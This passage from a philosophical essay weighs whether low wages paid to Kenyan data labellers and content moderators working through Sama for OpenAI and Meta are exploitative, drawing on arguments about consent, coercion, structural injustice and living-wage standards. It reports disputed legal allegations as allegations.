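If fairness within the deal were all that mattered, the employer would have no reason to prefer A to C, although the poor applicant needs the job much more. Berkey also thinks B might be better than C, even though the wage is exploitative. He adds that if it is unfair for some people to be poor through no fault of their own, fairness itself could count in favour of B.

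Kates replies that these are two kinds of fairness. An employer who rejects a woman out of sexism treats her unfairly, but he doesn't exploit her, because they have no deal. Kates also accepts that need can sometimes outweigh the duty to pay fairly. This seems right, but it doesn't help an employer who could have chosen A. The poor applicant's need is a reason to give her the job, but it is hard to see how it could be a reason to underpay her.

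The cake example has problems too. Kates leaves open how large the worker's share should be, so his argument alone can't show that $1.50 is too little. An employer may also object that the two sides aren't in symmetrical positions, because he could have hired any of a hundred people to do the same work. Kates would presumably answer that a claim comes from having helped to make something, and that the worker did help, whoever else might have done so.

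His theory also weakens the analogy with the paid rescue. He thinks that people who buy overpriced water after a disaster usually have no claim to it, because they didn't help to produce it. On his view, the seller may wrong them in some other way but doesn't exploit them. The drowning man didn't help to produce his rescue either. If Kates is right, the worker has a complaint that the drowning man lacks, and critics of low wages can make their case without the analogy.

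### Can the worker waive a fair wage?

Powell and Zwolinski also reply that even if hiring someone creates a duty to pay her fairly, she can release the firm from that duty to get the job. Faraci compares this with a debt. If you owe someone $100 and offer only $50, she may accept because she can't make you pay the rest, but you still owe it.

In *Exploitation's Grounding Problem*, Ferguson gives the most developed defence of consent. He grants that unfair terms are normally wrong but argues that valid consent removes this wrong. People can consent to buy cigarettes, which harm them, so they should be able to consent to a badly paid job that benefits them. They can also choose to work for nothing. Ferguson once thought of selling his old smartwatch, worth about $75, to a neighbour for $20, but gave it to her instead. If he could fairly sell it for $75 or give it away, he asks, why not sell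 it for something in between? He thinks the same reasoning applies to labour.

Ferguson holds that consent is invalid if it was obtained by deception, by pressure that stops someone from thinking clearly, or by coercion, which means threatening to do something one has no right to do. The boat owner on the calm lake coerces the drowning man because he threatens to withhold help he owes. A firm with no duty to hire anyone doesn't coerce an applicant by threatening not to hire her. So Ferguson can condemn the boat owner while accepting many low wages. He could also condemn an employer that misled workers about the job, as some of Sama's staff allege Sama did.

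This also lets him answer the comparison with a debt. A debtor who threatens to keep the whole $100 is threatening to withhold money he owes, so his creditor's agreement to take $50 isn't valid. The firm is free not to hire, so its threat is different. Faraci's example works against Ferguson only if the worker is already entitled to something when she bargains, and it is hard to say what that could be before she has done any work.

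Ferguson's comparison with gifts is less convincing. A volunteer wants to help the people she works for, but a worker who accepts $1.50 isn't trying to give the firm anything and would take $3 if she could get it. Ferguson considers this objection and replies that the employer may not know what she would have accepted, so whether he wronged her would be partly a matter of luck. But an employer who hires people in urgent need of money can usually guess that they aren't giving him a gift.

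Kates argues that a worker should not waive her claim, because waiving it makes it harder for others to hold out for fair pay. One person's decision makes little difference when employers are short of staff, but when many people are looking for work, employers can replace anyone who asks for more. This may well be true, but the rest of Kates's case assumes, for the sake of argument, that the deal harms nobody else. If accepting low pay does harm other workers, step 2 is false and Kates can reject the nonworseness argument without the cake example.

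### Does morality tell the firm to stay away?

The positions so far give different verdicts on a firm's three options, if we assume that $3 is a fair wage.

| Position | Hire nobody | Pay $1.50 | Pay $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nonworseness argument | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Ferguson, if consent is valid | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Faraci and Kates | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
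| Berkey | Wrong, if the firm does nothing else for the poor | Wrong | Permissible |
| Horton | Wrong, if hiring would spare someone serious harm at no cost | Wrong | Wrong, if a rise would still spare her serious harm at no cost |

Faraci and Kates have the most awkward consequence to explain, because they think a firm does wrong by paying $1.50 but not by hiring nobody, although the worker would much rather have the job. Ferguson calls this the paradox of exploitation. A rule against underpaying workers is supposed to protect them, but a firm can obey it by leaving them unemployed. Faraci quotes Ferguson's charge that principles which "prohibit what they are designed to promote" are inconsistent.

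In *Exploitation's Grounding Problem*, Ferguson makes a related point about rights. If a worker's interests give her a right to a fair wage, they should also give her a right to be hired, since having no job would be even worse for her than the unfair wage.

Faraci replies that the rule is meant to make people treat those they deal with fairly, as well as to make workers better off. Most people think that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save five others. If that rule is sensible, a rule can consistently forbid the act with the better result. Kates can also answer the point about rights, because on his theory the worker's right to a fair share comes from having helped to produce something, and an applicant whom the firm never hired has produced nothing for it.

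These replies may save the theory from contradiction, but we still need to know what to say to a firm that refuses to pay $3. Pummer's conditional permissions suggest an answer, although he doesn't discuss wages. The firm ought to pay $3 or hire nobody. If it is not going to pay $3, it may still hire people for less, so we can criticise the wage without advising the firm to leave.

There may be exceptions. Suppose you could give up both arms to save either a child's left arm or both that arm and another child's life. Pummer thinks saving only the arm might be so disrespectful to the child left to die that it would be better to do nothing. A critic could say that some jobs are similarly degrading, and that a firm offering nothing better should stay away. This would be hard to defend for a job the workers wanted to keep.

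Faraci also separates what the firm may do from what other people should do about it. In his example, the firm can choose to pay $3, but a government or campaigners can't make it do so. They can only allow the deal or end it. If they ended it, the worker would lose her job, so they should allow it even though the firm is acting wrongly. He also thinks they may not force the firm to hire her on fair terms, because it has a right not to hire. Zwolinski wrote in 2007 that there is a large gap between calling sweatshops evil and concluding that the law should ban them.

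This argument assumes that outsiders can't raise the wage without destroying the job, but sometimes they can, for example through a union or a minimum wage. A minimum wage doesn't force a firm to hire anyone, so Faraci's objection to forced hiring doesn't apply to it. Whether it would eliminate jobs is an economic question, and the answer may differ by industry.

An act's wrongness is also a poor measure of how much blame someone deserves. A person who loses both arms saving one child, when he could have saved two, has acted wrongly but has done more for others than most of us ever will. A firm that pays $1.50 makes no comparable sacrifice, but it may still have done more for its workers than a competitor that did nothing wrong. The firm may also owe its workers something afterwards. Faraci notes the philosopher Jeremy Snyder's suggestion that an exploiter whose deal was permissible overall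 may still have a duty to make up for the exploitation or help remove its causes.

Landström criticises both the terms of a low offer and the choice it creates. Landström uses Sukaina Hirji's idea of an *oppressive double bind*, a choice in which a person helps to maintain her own oppression whatever she does. Hirji's example is an untenured professor, the only woman and only person of colour in her department, whom minority students often ask for support. If she helps them, she has less time for the research her career depends on and reinforces a system that puts extra burdens on people like her. If she refuses, she helps to keep the field as it is.

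Landström thinks many applicants to sweatshops are in the same position. If they take the job, they confirm that people will work on such terms, but if they refuse, they remain in the poverty that made the job attractive. Landström concludes that those who benefit from structural injustice have a duty not to put its victims in this position, and that paying a fair wage is one way to meet that duty.

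This explains why someone might resent an offer that she is right to accept. But the worker was poor before the firm arrived, and without its offer she would have had fewer options. The duty not to offer poor people bad choices is also a negative one, so a firm could comply by never making an offer, which leads back to Ferguson's paradox. Landström presents this duty as an addition to the duties to help that Berkey defends. Without those, it gives firms another reason to stay away.

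### How people judge mixed motives

Psychologists have found that people sometimes think worse of someone who does a little good than of someone who does none. In *Tainted Altruism* (2014), George Newman and Daylian Cain described a man who volunteers at a woman's workplace because he wants to win her affection. Participants who read that she worked at a homeless shelter judged him less moral than those who read that she worked at a coffee shop, although only the shelter work helped people in need. Participants who read both versions did not judge him more harshly for helping at the shelter.

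Another experiment used a campaign in which the clothing company Gap gave part of its profits to charity. People thought less badly of the company for keeping the rest when the researchers reminded them that it could have given nothing. Newman and Cain argue that people think about how much more good someone could have done when he does good for selfish reasons, but usually not when he is merely selfish.

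The experiments were about charity and self-interest, so they are only indirect evidence about wages. But they give a reason to distrust the common feeling that OpenAI behaved worse than a company that hired no one in Kenya. A reader who learns that OpenAI's contractor paid less than two dollars an hour will naturally think of a better wage, but is unlikely to consider what the other company could have done for people in Kenya. The feeling may come from comparing only OpenAI's conduct with a better alternative.

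The experiments don't show that it is a mistake to think about the better wage. In the case of the two children, it is wrong to save only one because the rescuer could save both. That judgment is also less open to suspicion than a reaction to a single news story, because people who consider the case see all the options, including doing nothing. Someone who compares OpenAI with a more generous version of itself should also compare the companies that stayed away with more generous versions of themselves. Horton and Berkey would expect many of those companies to look bad too.

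## Does it matter whether the employer helped to make the alternatives poor?

In the cases so far, the man was already drowning when the boat owner found him, and the worker was already poor when the firm arrived. The defence of low wages depends on this, because it credits the firm with leaving the worker better off than if it had stayed away. If the firm helped to make her other options poor, she might have been better off had it never come.

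### From a push to a storm

If the boat owner on the calm lake pushed the drowning man in, the right baseline is the man's situation before the push, when he was on the shore, dry and with all his money. A free rescue undoes only part of the harm. The boat owner may not charge even the $20 that a passer-by could charge, and he owes the man compensation for the fright and the ruined phone.

Zimmerman describes a less direct case. Someone knows that a man is going boating and can't swim, and takes the life jacket out of the boat. The boat capsizes for an unrelated reason, and the culprit offers an easy rescue in return for the man's life savings. The baseline is now the man in the water with a life jacket. If the jacket would certainly have kept him afloat until help came, the culprit owes him a free rescue here too. If it would have given him only a 60% chance of survival, the culprit took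 that chance away and may not charge for restoring it. The man would have faced the other 40% chance of drowning anyway, and for that part of the danger the culprit is in the same position as a passer-by.

Now suppose that the boat owner persuaded the town not to hire lifeguards. His part in the danger is harder to measure, because the council made the decision and might have made it without him. Perhaps his campaign cut the chance of a lifeguard being on duty from 50% to 30%. It also matters whether he opposed lifeguards because he sells rescues or because he thought they were a waste of his taxes. If he did it because he sells rescues, he should at least not profit from winning, so he should charge no more than he could have charged on a guarded beach, which is close to nothing.

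In another version, a ferry company neglects its boats and one of them sinks. The boat owner has learned that he can make good money from rescues along this route. The passengers would be safe if the company had done its duty, and their claim against it should be measured from that baseline. The boat owner didn't cause the neglect, so he may charge the normal price for a rescue, just as a contractor may charge the normal price to rebuild a burned house. If he charges more because the company has left people desperate, he is profiting from its wrong and has a reason to hope that it never repairs its boats.

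Finally, a storm may have capsized the man's boat an hour before the owner rowed past. Nobody did wrong, so the man's baseline needs no correction and is still drowning. Only the duty of easy rescue or a standard of fair pricing limits the fee.

We can correct a wage in the same way. Suppose a worker could earn $2 an hour at a street market, but a firm got the market closed and now she can earn only $1 elsewhere. An hour of her work is worth $5 to the firm. If a fair wage divides the gain equally, it is $3 when we start from the $1 she can earn now, but $3.50 when we start from the $2 she could have earned. A firm that uses the lower figure gains 50 cents an hour from having closed the market. If it pays her $1.50, it can truthfully say that she earns 50 cents more than she could elsewhere, although she earns 50 cents less than she did before.

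### Two factories on an island

In Zimmerman's main example, which he credits to the philosopher Stephen Stich, an island has two factories, and the jobs in both are much worse than those on the mainland. The owner of one factory kidnaps a man from the mainland, leaves him on the beach, and offers him a job the next day. The owner of the other factory, who had no part in the kidnapping, sees the man's situation and makes him the same offer. The man will starve unless he takes one of the jobs.

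Zimmerman grants that both owners exploit the man if the wage is unfairly low, but he thinks only the kidnapper coerces him. Both owners wrong him by offering an exploitative wage, and the kidnapper also wrongs him by making him dependent on such an offer.

This seems right, and it partly answers the question. An employer can exploit people without having caused their poverty, but causing it is a further wrong that a better wage doesn't put right. If both owners doubled their pay, the innocent one might owe nothing more, but the kidnapper would still owe the man a passage home. The kidnapper also can't use the nonworseness argument, because he had no right to leave the man on the beach and the man was better off before they met.

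Zimmerman turned the example into a general test, under which a wage offer is coercive if workers would strongly prefer some feasible alternative to their present situation and employers prevent them from having it. An employer who merely declines to help can argue that an alternative is unfeasible because providing it would cost too much, but an employer who is holding the workers back can't. For example, freeing slaves is feasible even if their owner would lose a great deal by it.

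He said employers might prevent workers from having something better by breaking unions, lobbying for laws that weaken unions, resisting safety rules, or threatening to move their plants to places where unions are weak. He didn't claim to know how often real employers met his test. Many of these acts take some coordination. In a competitive market, a worker who lost one offer would get an identical one from another employer, so an offer can meet the test only if we imagine that every offer of that kind is gone.

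In his 1983 reply, *Zimmerman on Coercive Wage Offers*, Alexander objected that every offer is coercive by this test, because employers always prevent workers from having something they would prefer. He wrote that even an offer of $10,000 a week to teach would coerce him, since his employer prevents him from writing cheques on its bank account. The innocent factory owner likewise stops the stranded man from taking over the factory.

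To avoid this result, Zimmerman has to distinguish preventing someone from having a thing from merely not providing it. Alexander doubted that he could. The difference can't be between acting and doing nothing, because guarding a safe is an act. If it depends on who has a right to what, the argument is again about property rights, which Zimmerman had wanted to avoid. The remaining test is whether the worker would have had the thing if the employer didn't exist. But without an employer who owns land, the worker might have had that land, so owning scarce land would turn ordinary job offers into coercion, under socialism as well as capitalism. Alexander concluded that we should argue about whether property is justly distributed, not about coercion.

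In *More on Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman accepted a narrower version of the comparison with a world without the employer. An owner who guards his factory only stops the man from taking the owner's property. But if the man starts to build a boat out of driftwood and the owner's henchmen smash it, or if the owner guesses his plan and buys up all the wood on the island, the owner prevents him from escaping by his own efforts. Zimmerman added the case of an owner who is about to sell his factory but refuses when he learns that the buyers are his own workers, who want to run it as a cooperative.

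This answers the example of the bank account, but it doesn't avoid moral judgments. An owner who buys the wood because he needs a new roof strands the man just as surely. A firm that rents the last large office in town may keep out a rival that would have paid more, and most people would call that ordinary competition. To explain why smashing the boat is worse, we have to say that the owner had no right to do it. A case in Zimmerman's first article shows the difficulty. A man needs a car to earn his living, and someone takes it and will return it only if he does a disagreeable task. This is plainly coercion if the man had bought the car. Zimmerman wasn't sure whether it is coercion if the man had stolen the car from the person who took it back, although the only important difference between the cases is a moral one.

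The loss is small when judging a wage, because we can ask Zimmerman's factual question, what the workers would have had if the employer had not acted as it did, and then ask separately whether the employer was entitled to act that way.

### When nobody in particular pushed

In his reply to Alexander, Zimmerman conceded that he had paid too little attention to circumstances. An economic system may force people to accept bad wages even if no person or group coerces them. The philosopher G. A. Cohen made a related point with the example of a locked room. Any one of the people inside can use the key to leave, but the door then locks for good. Each person is free to leave only if the others stay, so as a group they are trapped. Similarly, any one labeller in Nairobi might find an office job in a bank, but the banks couldn't hire them all.

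Iris Marion Young called such situations structural injustice, meaning unjust disadvantage that many people produce together, mostly by following accepted rules. Sweatshops were among her main examples. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she argued that everyone who takes part in an unjust structure shares a responsibility to change it, including shoppers who buy clothes made in sweatshops. Unlike blame, this responsibility concerns what people should do from now on. They can meet it only by acting together, and those with more power or privilege have more of it.

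Thomas Pogge made a stronger accusation in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002). He argued that the governments of rich countries impose global rules that predictably keep people poor, even though feasible changes would leave fewer people poor. For example, other countries let whoever holds power in a state sell its oil and borrow in its name, however he came to power. This rewards coups and leaves the population with the debts. If Pogge is right, rich countries are more like the man who campaigned against lifeguards than like a passer-by after a storm. Critics such as Mathias Risse reply that the global order has helped the poor compared with earlier centuries. Pogge compares it with the rules we could have had instead, so they disagree partly about which baseline to use.

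Other philosophers concentrate on people who profit from an injustice they may not have caused. In *Taking Advantage of Injustice* (2013), Erik Malmqvist argued that such people become complicit in reproducing the injustice, even if the other party consents and gains. In *Exploitation as a Path to Development* (2013), Michael Randall Barnes accepted for the sake of argument that sweatshop jobs might be permissible because of their benefits. He thought there would still be a duty to address the conditions that make such bargains possible, and that the nonworseness claim leaves out this duty because it concerns only the deal itself. Berkey's argument about multinationals is partly of the same kind.

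These wider claims can spread responsibility too thinly to settle what any particular wage should be. Suppose unjust global rules have cut a worker's alternatives from $2 an hour to $1, and one company is responsible for a thousandth of that cut. Correcting for the company's share raises her baseline by a tenth of a cent. If a fair wage divides the gain equally, the fair wage rises by half as much, a twentieth of a cent.

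Young could accept this, since she wasn't trying to set wages. Her view gives a large company a reason to press for better standards across its industry, even if its own pay is fair.

Views about taking advantage of injustice avoid the arithmetic, because they don't require the firm to have caused the injustice. If a firm pays less because injustice has weakened the worker's position, it takes the whole advantage, so we could use the full $2 as her baseline. But we would need to know that she would have earned $2 in a juster world, and such figures are hard to find. The argument also applies to every employer who benefits from the same low wages, including a Nairobi shopkeeper and a family that hires a cleaner. A critic who wants to single out a multinational needs a further reason, such as that it could more easily afford to pay more, or that it did something to keep wages low.

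### What the companies did in Kenya

The most direct accusation concerns Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi in 2019. Sama dismissed him. Motaung says this was because he was organising his colleagues to ask for better pay and conditions. Sama accused him of bullying and coercing colleagues and of putting its relationship with its client at risk. He sued Sama and Meta in 2022. In September 2024 Meta lost an appeal over whether Kenyan courts could hear the moderators' claims against it, but the ruling didn't decide whether the claims were true.

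If Motaung is right, Sama took away the alternative of doing the same job on terms the workers had bargained for together, which is something like smashing the half-built boat. Dismissing one organiser can also frighten many others. If Sama is right, it dismissed a bully, and his colleagues lost nothing they were entitled to. Muthoni reports that in a later suit a worker under the code name MAE accuses Meta and Sama of intimidating staff and dismissing those who didn't comply. Similar complaints from different people make a pattern more likely, but this one is also an allegation.

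Blacklisting would be closer to taking away the life jacket. After Sama left content moderation in 2023, Meta used another contractor in Nairobi, Majorel, which the French company Teleperformance later bought. Former Sama moderators allege in court that Majorel turned them away because they had worked for Sama, and they hold Meta responsible as well. The companies have contested the suit, and the allegation is unproved. It is serious because a moderator's experience is worth most to another moderation company. If both contractors work for the same client, that client can close off the workers' best alternative. Even the moderators Majorel hired may not have found better conditions. Radio France Internationale reported in *Une multinationale française mise en accusation par plusieurs associations* that a French union and two Kenyan groups served formal notice on Teleperformance in September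 2026, accusing its Kenyan subsidiary of disregarding workers' fundamental rights.

Moderators also sign confidentiality agreements. Motaung has said that he signed his before he learned what he would be looking at. A promise not to reveal whose posts one has read protects users and doesn't limit a worker's other options. But if workers aren't allowed to describe their pay or conditions, applicants can't find out what the job involves, and staff can't easily compare terms or explain their experience to a new employer. Workers say the agreements silenced them. Whether Sama's agreements kept them from discussing pay and conditions depends on the wording and on how managers enforced it.

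Sama's late founder warned about distorting the local labour market, and the disagreement is about whether that was a good reason to keep pay near local levels. If Sama had doubled its pay, some clerks and teachers would have left their jobs to label images, and their employers might have had to raise pay to keep staff, which would have cost the employers money but benefited their workers. A better reason to worry is that people may turn down other work while they wait for an unusually well-paid job, as some trainees in the Nairobi trial seem to have done. But with at most a few thousand staff in a city of more than four million people, Sama was probably too small for either effect to be large.

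Declining to raise local wages is also different from lowering them. Sama would have lowered them if it had agreed with other employers to hold pay down, but the founder's remark isn't evidence of such an agreement.

### The outsourcing bill

Of the disputes, the one over the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024 looks most like a campaign against lifeguards. The text, in Mzalendo's *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), would make an outsourcing company responsible for any claim its employees bring under their contracts. The company could not use as a defence that someone else had benefited from their work.

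TechCabal's *Kenya proposes new law to hold outsourcing firms liable for employee claims* presented this as a protection for workers. Kimani Ichung'wah, the majority leader in the National Assembly, told lawmakers that the bill would recognise remote workers as employees and open up more jobs, Capital FM reported in July 2026. Workers who challenged the bill in court argue that it would place liability on the outsourcing firm alone, even when the technology company provides the tools and manages the work, according to Radio Generation's *Senate resists court challenge to tech firms’ immunity law*.

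The bill doesn't say that only the contractor is liable, and it doesn't expressly release the client. It defines an employer as whoever entered into the contract of service. A client could use that definition to argue that only the contractor is responsible, but the present Employment Act defines the term in much the same way. The workers' fear is still reasonable, because nobody can be sure how a court would read the new clause. Who is liable matters more now that Sama is liquidating, as Perrigo reported, because a worker who can sue only the contractor may win and find no money left.

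The petitioners allege that Meta and Sama lobbied for the bill after the 2024 appeal ruling. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary, they also claim that the President promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits, and that the Majority Leader confirmed that technology companies had threatened to withdraw their investments. The Standard's *Ruto's push to protect Big Tech sparks constitutional showdown* adds that, by the President's account, the outsourcing company had planned to move to Uganda "because many of us were giving them trouble". Public remarks like these can be checked against recordings, so they are stronger evidence than the lobbying allegation, which the petitioners infer partly from the timing.

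The government gives a more general reason for the bill, which its memorandum describes as creating a good environment for business. The bill also deals with land, housing and counterfeit goods. According to the Republic of Kenya's *Explainer of the Proposed Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024* (2024), the trade ministry had consulted the public in September 2024 on ways to attract and "de-risk" private investment. Both accounts could be true, since a government that wants investment has a reason to give investors what they ask for.

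The Senate passed the bill in August 2025. *Court declines to halt controversial business laws bill* (Lawi, 2026) reported that the High Court had dismissed the petition as premature, because the National Assembly could still change or reject the bill. Gig workers have asked for changes to three clauses that they think favour foreign investors, according to Kipruto's *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*. In November 2026 Mzalendo, which tracks the Kenyan parliament, still showed no presidential assent, so the outsourcing clauses have not yet taken away anyone's legal rights, whoever wanted them. A different law with the same name took effect in December 2024. It deals with banking, standards and special economic zones, according to EY's *Kenya enacts Business Laws (Amendment) Act, 2024* (2025).

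### What the companies found when they arrived

Work was scarce in Nairobi long before data labelling began there. The International Labour Organization's 1972 report on Kenya, *Employment, Incomes and Equality*, made the term "informal sector" widely known. It described people who made a living from small trades and repairs because there were too few formal jobs. Sama began 36 years later, so it didn't create the conditions that made its jobs attractive, whatever it did afterwards.

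Each company that opened an office also gave workers another place to apply, as a second boat on the lake would. The trial suggests that those who got in did benefit. Changes in Kenyan law have not always favoured the companies. In *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers*, Omelo and Nyarianya report a ruling that outsourced workers may join unions and benefit from collective agreements at their workplaces.

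But there can be less competition than the number of contractors suggests, because two contractors that depend on the same client are like two rescue boats with one owner. Capital FM reported that most of the people whom Sama made redundant in April 2026 had worked on one programme for Meta.

### Lowering the alternatives or finding them low

Defenders of the companies usually ask what Nairobi would be like without them, and it would probably have fewer jobs. But the companies could still have made workers' alternatives worse. A boat owner who has rescued two people this summer still owes a free rescue to a man he pushes into the water. To find out whether a company made the alternatives worse, we should imagine that it stayed but didn't dismiss the organiser, block the applicants or campaign for the law. If the workers would then have had better options, the company did make their alternatives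 worse, and we can ask whether it was entitled to.

The best evidence about the alleged blacklist would be Majorel's instructions to its recruiters and its hiring records. If Majorel rejected former Sama moderators much more often than equally experienced applicants, the companies would need to explain why. Researchers could also send out pairs of applications that differ only in whether the applicant had worked for Sama. A court could compare Motaung's treatment with that of people who faced similar complaints but had not tried to organise anyone. A company letter proposing the bill's disputed clause would be much stronger evidence than the order of events. If Sama had been looking for premises in Uganda before it asked for help, its warning about leaving would look more like an honest statement about costs.

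A company's claim that the alternatives were already poor would have more support if pay for similar workers was just as low before it arrived, and held steady or rose as it hired. In the Nairobi trial, the control group's incomes rose. This is some evidence that Sama wasn't shutting people out of other work at the time, but it doesn't rule out that they would have done even better in a freer market.

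Events after the OpenAI work began in late 2021 cannot have weakened the labellers' position when they took those jobs.

| Conduct | When | Status | Could it have weakened the labellers' position in 2021? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissal of Motaung | 2019 | Dismissal undisputed; he says it was for organising, and Sama accused him of bullying | Yes, if it discouraged others from organising |
| Confidentiality agreements | From at least 2019 | Moderators report signing them; their silencing effect is alleged | Possibly, if they covered pay and conditions |
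| Keeping pay near local levels | By 2018 | Stated openly by Sama's founder | It limited their pay, but probably not their other options |
| Blacklisting at Majorel | 2023 | Alleged by former moderators and contested by the companies | No |
| Outsourcing bill | From 2024 | Text public, lobbying alleged by petitioners, not law by November 2026 | No |

The accusation that the companies worsened the workers' alternatives is therefore stronger for the Facebook moderators than for the people who labelled text for OpenAI, which isn't accused of any of the conduct in the table. The labellers' best argument of this kind is against Sama, and it depends mainly on why Sama dismissed Motaung. If Sama dismissed him for organising, it can't treat the lack of a union as a local condition that it found when it came to Nairobi.

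## What would a fair wage have been?

Poor alternatives lower the wage a worker will accept, but they don't settle what an employer ought to pay her. Philosophers have proposed several standards for a fair wage, and some of them give a figure for the Kenyan labellers. Those figures depend on the labellers' pay, the price OpenAI paid for their work and what they could have earned elsewhere. Perrigo put an agent's take-home pay at $1.32 to $1.44 an hour, rounded here to $1.40, and OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour.

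A typical applicant's reservation wage for harmless work was probably between 60 cents and $1 an hour. In the trial by Atkin and colleagues, the control group worked 27.3 hours a week, or about 118 hours a month, and earned 13,440 shillings a month. That is 114 shillings an hour, or about $1 at the exchange rate of late 2021. But a month at Sama was 198 hours, so an applicant who cared only about monthly income could have matched the control group's at 68 shillings an hour, or about 60 cents. The calculations below use $1, though an unemployed applicant might have accepted less, and prices rose somewhat between the trial and the OpenAI contracts.

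### The price in a competitive market

Alan Wertheimer tentatively proposed that a fair price is the price people would agree on in a competitive market. Snyder's *Needs Exploitation* (2008) explains that the buyers and sellers in this imagined market are well informed and under no special pressure. An employer can pay a desperate worker the market wage without exploiting her, because he would have to pay a less desperate worker the same.

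By this standard, Sama's ordinary pay looks acceptable. Agents got roughly 35 cents an hour extra for reading explicit material. Without that extra pay, they would have taken home about $1.05 an hour, close to what the control group earned.

More competition among contractors might not have raised the labellers' pay much, even though OpenAI was paying $12.50 an hour. When many people can do a job and need work, a contractor has little reason to outbid its rivals for staff and is more likely to compete by offering clients a lower price. In a more competitive industry, OpenAI might have paid $8 an hour while the labellers still earned about $1. Wertheimer's standard limits what Sama could fairly keep, but the difference could go to OpenAI rather than to the labellers.

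The assumption that workers are well informed matters more. People who knew what reading descriptions of abuse all day could do to them would have wanted more money than people who didn't. If they would have wanted another $2 an hour, the competitive wage was about $3, and the labellers got less than half of that.

In *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price*, Richard (2021) argues that market prices can't show that a wage is fair. Defenders of low wages reason that if an employer could afford to pay more, a rival would already be offering more, so a competitive wage must be the fairest one available. Richard replies by imagining two widget factories. In one, workers compete for jobs but then take orders from the owners. In the other, workers rent a place on the assembly line each day, buy half-finished widgets from the person before them, add a screw and sell them to the next person.

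Competition sets every price in the second factory, so by Wertheimer's standard all of them should be fair. But so much haggling wastes time and money, and everyone ends up poorer. The ordinary factory produces more because it replaces competition with management. If its owners paid workers what they would have earned in the second factory, there would be money left over, and we couldn't use competition to decide who should get it.

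A defender can answer that competition for the jobs themselves is enough. Richard then imagines a company that opens a mine in an isolated village and pays barely enough to live on, although it could easily pay more. If armed guards kept other employers out, the defender can call the wage unfair. But if other employers stayed away because the village was expensive to reach, nobody interfered with competition, and on this view the wage is fair. To support that verdict, the defender has to argue that whatever results from voluntary exchange is just. This is a libertarian theory of justice, and economics alone can't establish it.

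The factories are the weaker example, because Wertheimer was asking about competition for jobs and had no reason to want an auction for every task. But Richard's conclusion seems right. A competitive wage can be very low just because many people need work. Snyder adds that colonial rule, wars or trade laws that favour rich countries may also lower it, and that an employer who pays the market wage then pays less because of them.

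### The price without earlier injustice

Hillel Steiner's theory corrects for such causes. Ferguson illustrates it with a car auction. The seller will accept $500, one bidder will pay up to $800 and another up to $1,000. A thief steals the richer bidder's wallet, and the other bidder buys the car for $600. Without the theft, the price would have been at least $810. The seller therefore loses at least $210 because of a crime against somebody else, and on Steiner's view the buyer exploits her.

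A wage is harder to correct in this way. In another of Ferguson's cases, a woman lives on $100,000 a year from an investment and would take a job only if it paid more than $40,000. Someone steals the investment. An employer who usually pays $30,000 sees that she is desperate and hires her for $20,000. Without the theft she would not have worked for him, so we can't ask what he would have paid her. Ferguson suggests comparing how well the two situations satisfy her preferences. This comparison explains why she has a complaint, but it doesn't determine what the employer should pay.

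The same problem arises in Nairobi. Snyder points out that an employer would have to work out how colonial history, farm subsidies in rich countries and the oppression of women had affected a worker's prospects. Even if the employer could do this, someone with the opportunities of a just world would probably want an exceptionally high wage for monotonous work. Steiner's standard could at best correct for a single known wrong. If Sama dismissed Daniel Motaung for organising, for example, we could try to estimate what wage a union would have won, but nobody has a figure for that.

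### A wage that meets basic needs

Ruth Sample, in *Exploitation: What It Is and Why It's Wrong* (2003), argues that exploiters fail to respect people, for example by neglecting what they need for a decent life while profiting from them. Respect alone doesn't determine how much a fair wage would be. Berkey notes that an employer might pay slightly more than he has to out of real concern for his workers. He wouldn't be treating them as mere tools, but most people would still think he exploited them if he could easily pay far more.

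Snyder's version is more specific. Everyone has a general duty to help people meet their basic needs, and we can normally choose whom to help. But an employer who profits from someone's full-time work owes this help to that worker in particular. He must give up as much of his gain as he reasonably can until she has enough for a decent life. He may keep enough to live well, but not buy luxuries with money that would lift his workers out of poverty.

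Suppose Bill, a billionaire, and Debbie, whose factory barely survives, pay the same very low wage. Snyder thinks Bill exploits his workers and Debbie doesn't, because raising wages would put her out of business. She still has to look for improvements she can afford, such as safer equipment or cheap, healthy meals.

To apply this to the labellers, we need to know what a decent life cost. Estimates vary widely, and the ones below are for other parts of Kenya.

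| Place | Monthly living wage | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Rural Kericho | 26,932 shillings before tax | June 2022 |
| Towns around Lake Naivasha | About 33,600 shillings after tax | September 2025 |
| Coast region | 54,000 shillings before tax | 2021 |

The Kericho figure comes from the Global Living Wage Coalition's *Update report Kenya Rural Kericho 2023 June* (2023). For Naivasha, the Coalition's *Non-Metropolitan Urban Kenya* puts a family's costs at 56,762 shillings and assumes 1.69 earners, which gives about 33,600 shillings per earner. Kenyan prices rose by roughly a quarter between early 2022 and 2025, so this is equivalent to about 27,000 shillings at the prices when the labellers were working. The estimate for the coast comes from IDH (2021), a Dutch organisation that promotes sustainable trade, and used a different method.

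An agent's basic salary and bonus came to about 29,600 shillings a month before tax. (Perrigo's figure of $1.32 an hour implies slightly more for a 198-hour month, perhaps because he counted fewer hours or included some commission.) This pay was above the rural estimate, probably close to the Naivasha estimate after tax, and only a little over half the estimate for the coast. Rents are higher in Nairobi than in Naivasha, so the pay was probably too low to support a family decently in the city.

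The bonus arguably shouldn't count, because it paid workers for reading the worst material. Nobody should have to read descriptions of child abuse to earn a living wage. The basic salary of 21,000 shillings was below even the rural estimate.

A defender could reply that most of these workers had no spouse or children to support. Only about 15% of the people in the Nairobi trial were married when they applied, and they had about one child for every three people. Their immediate needs were therefore lower, but some may have been supporting parents or siblings, and a wage on which nobody can afford children is a poor long-term standard.

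Sollars and Englander (2016), in *Sweatshops*, object to the theory itself. They add a third employer, Big Deborah, who has Debbie's struggling factory and a private fortune as large as Bill's. If employing people creates a duty to meet their needs, she must subsidise their wages out of her fortune. They find this implausible, and think Bill's real fault is taking too much of what his business earns, which is a complaint about fair shares. But it isn't obviously absurd to expect a billionaire to top up the wages of people who work for her full-time and can't afford enough food. We might just hesitate to call her failure to do so exploitation if she makes nothing from their work.

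### Dividing the gain equally

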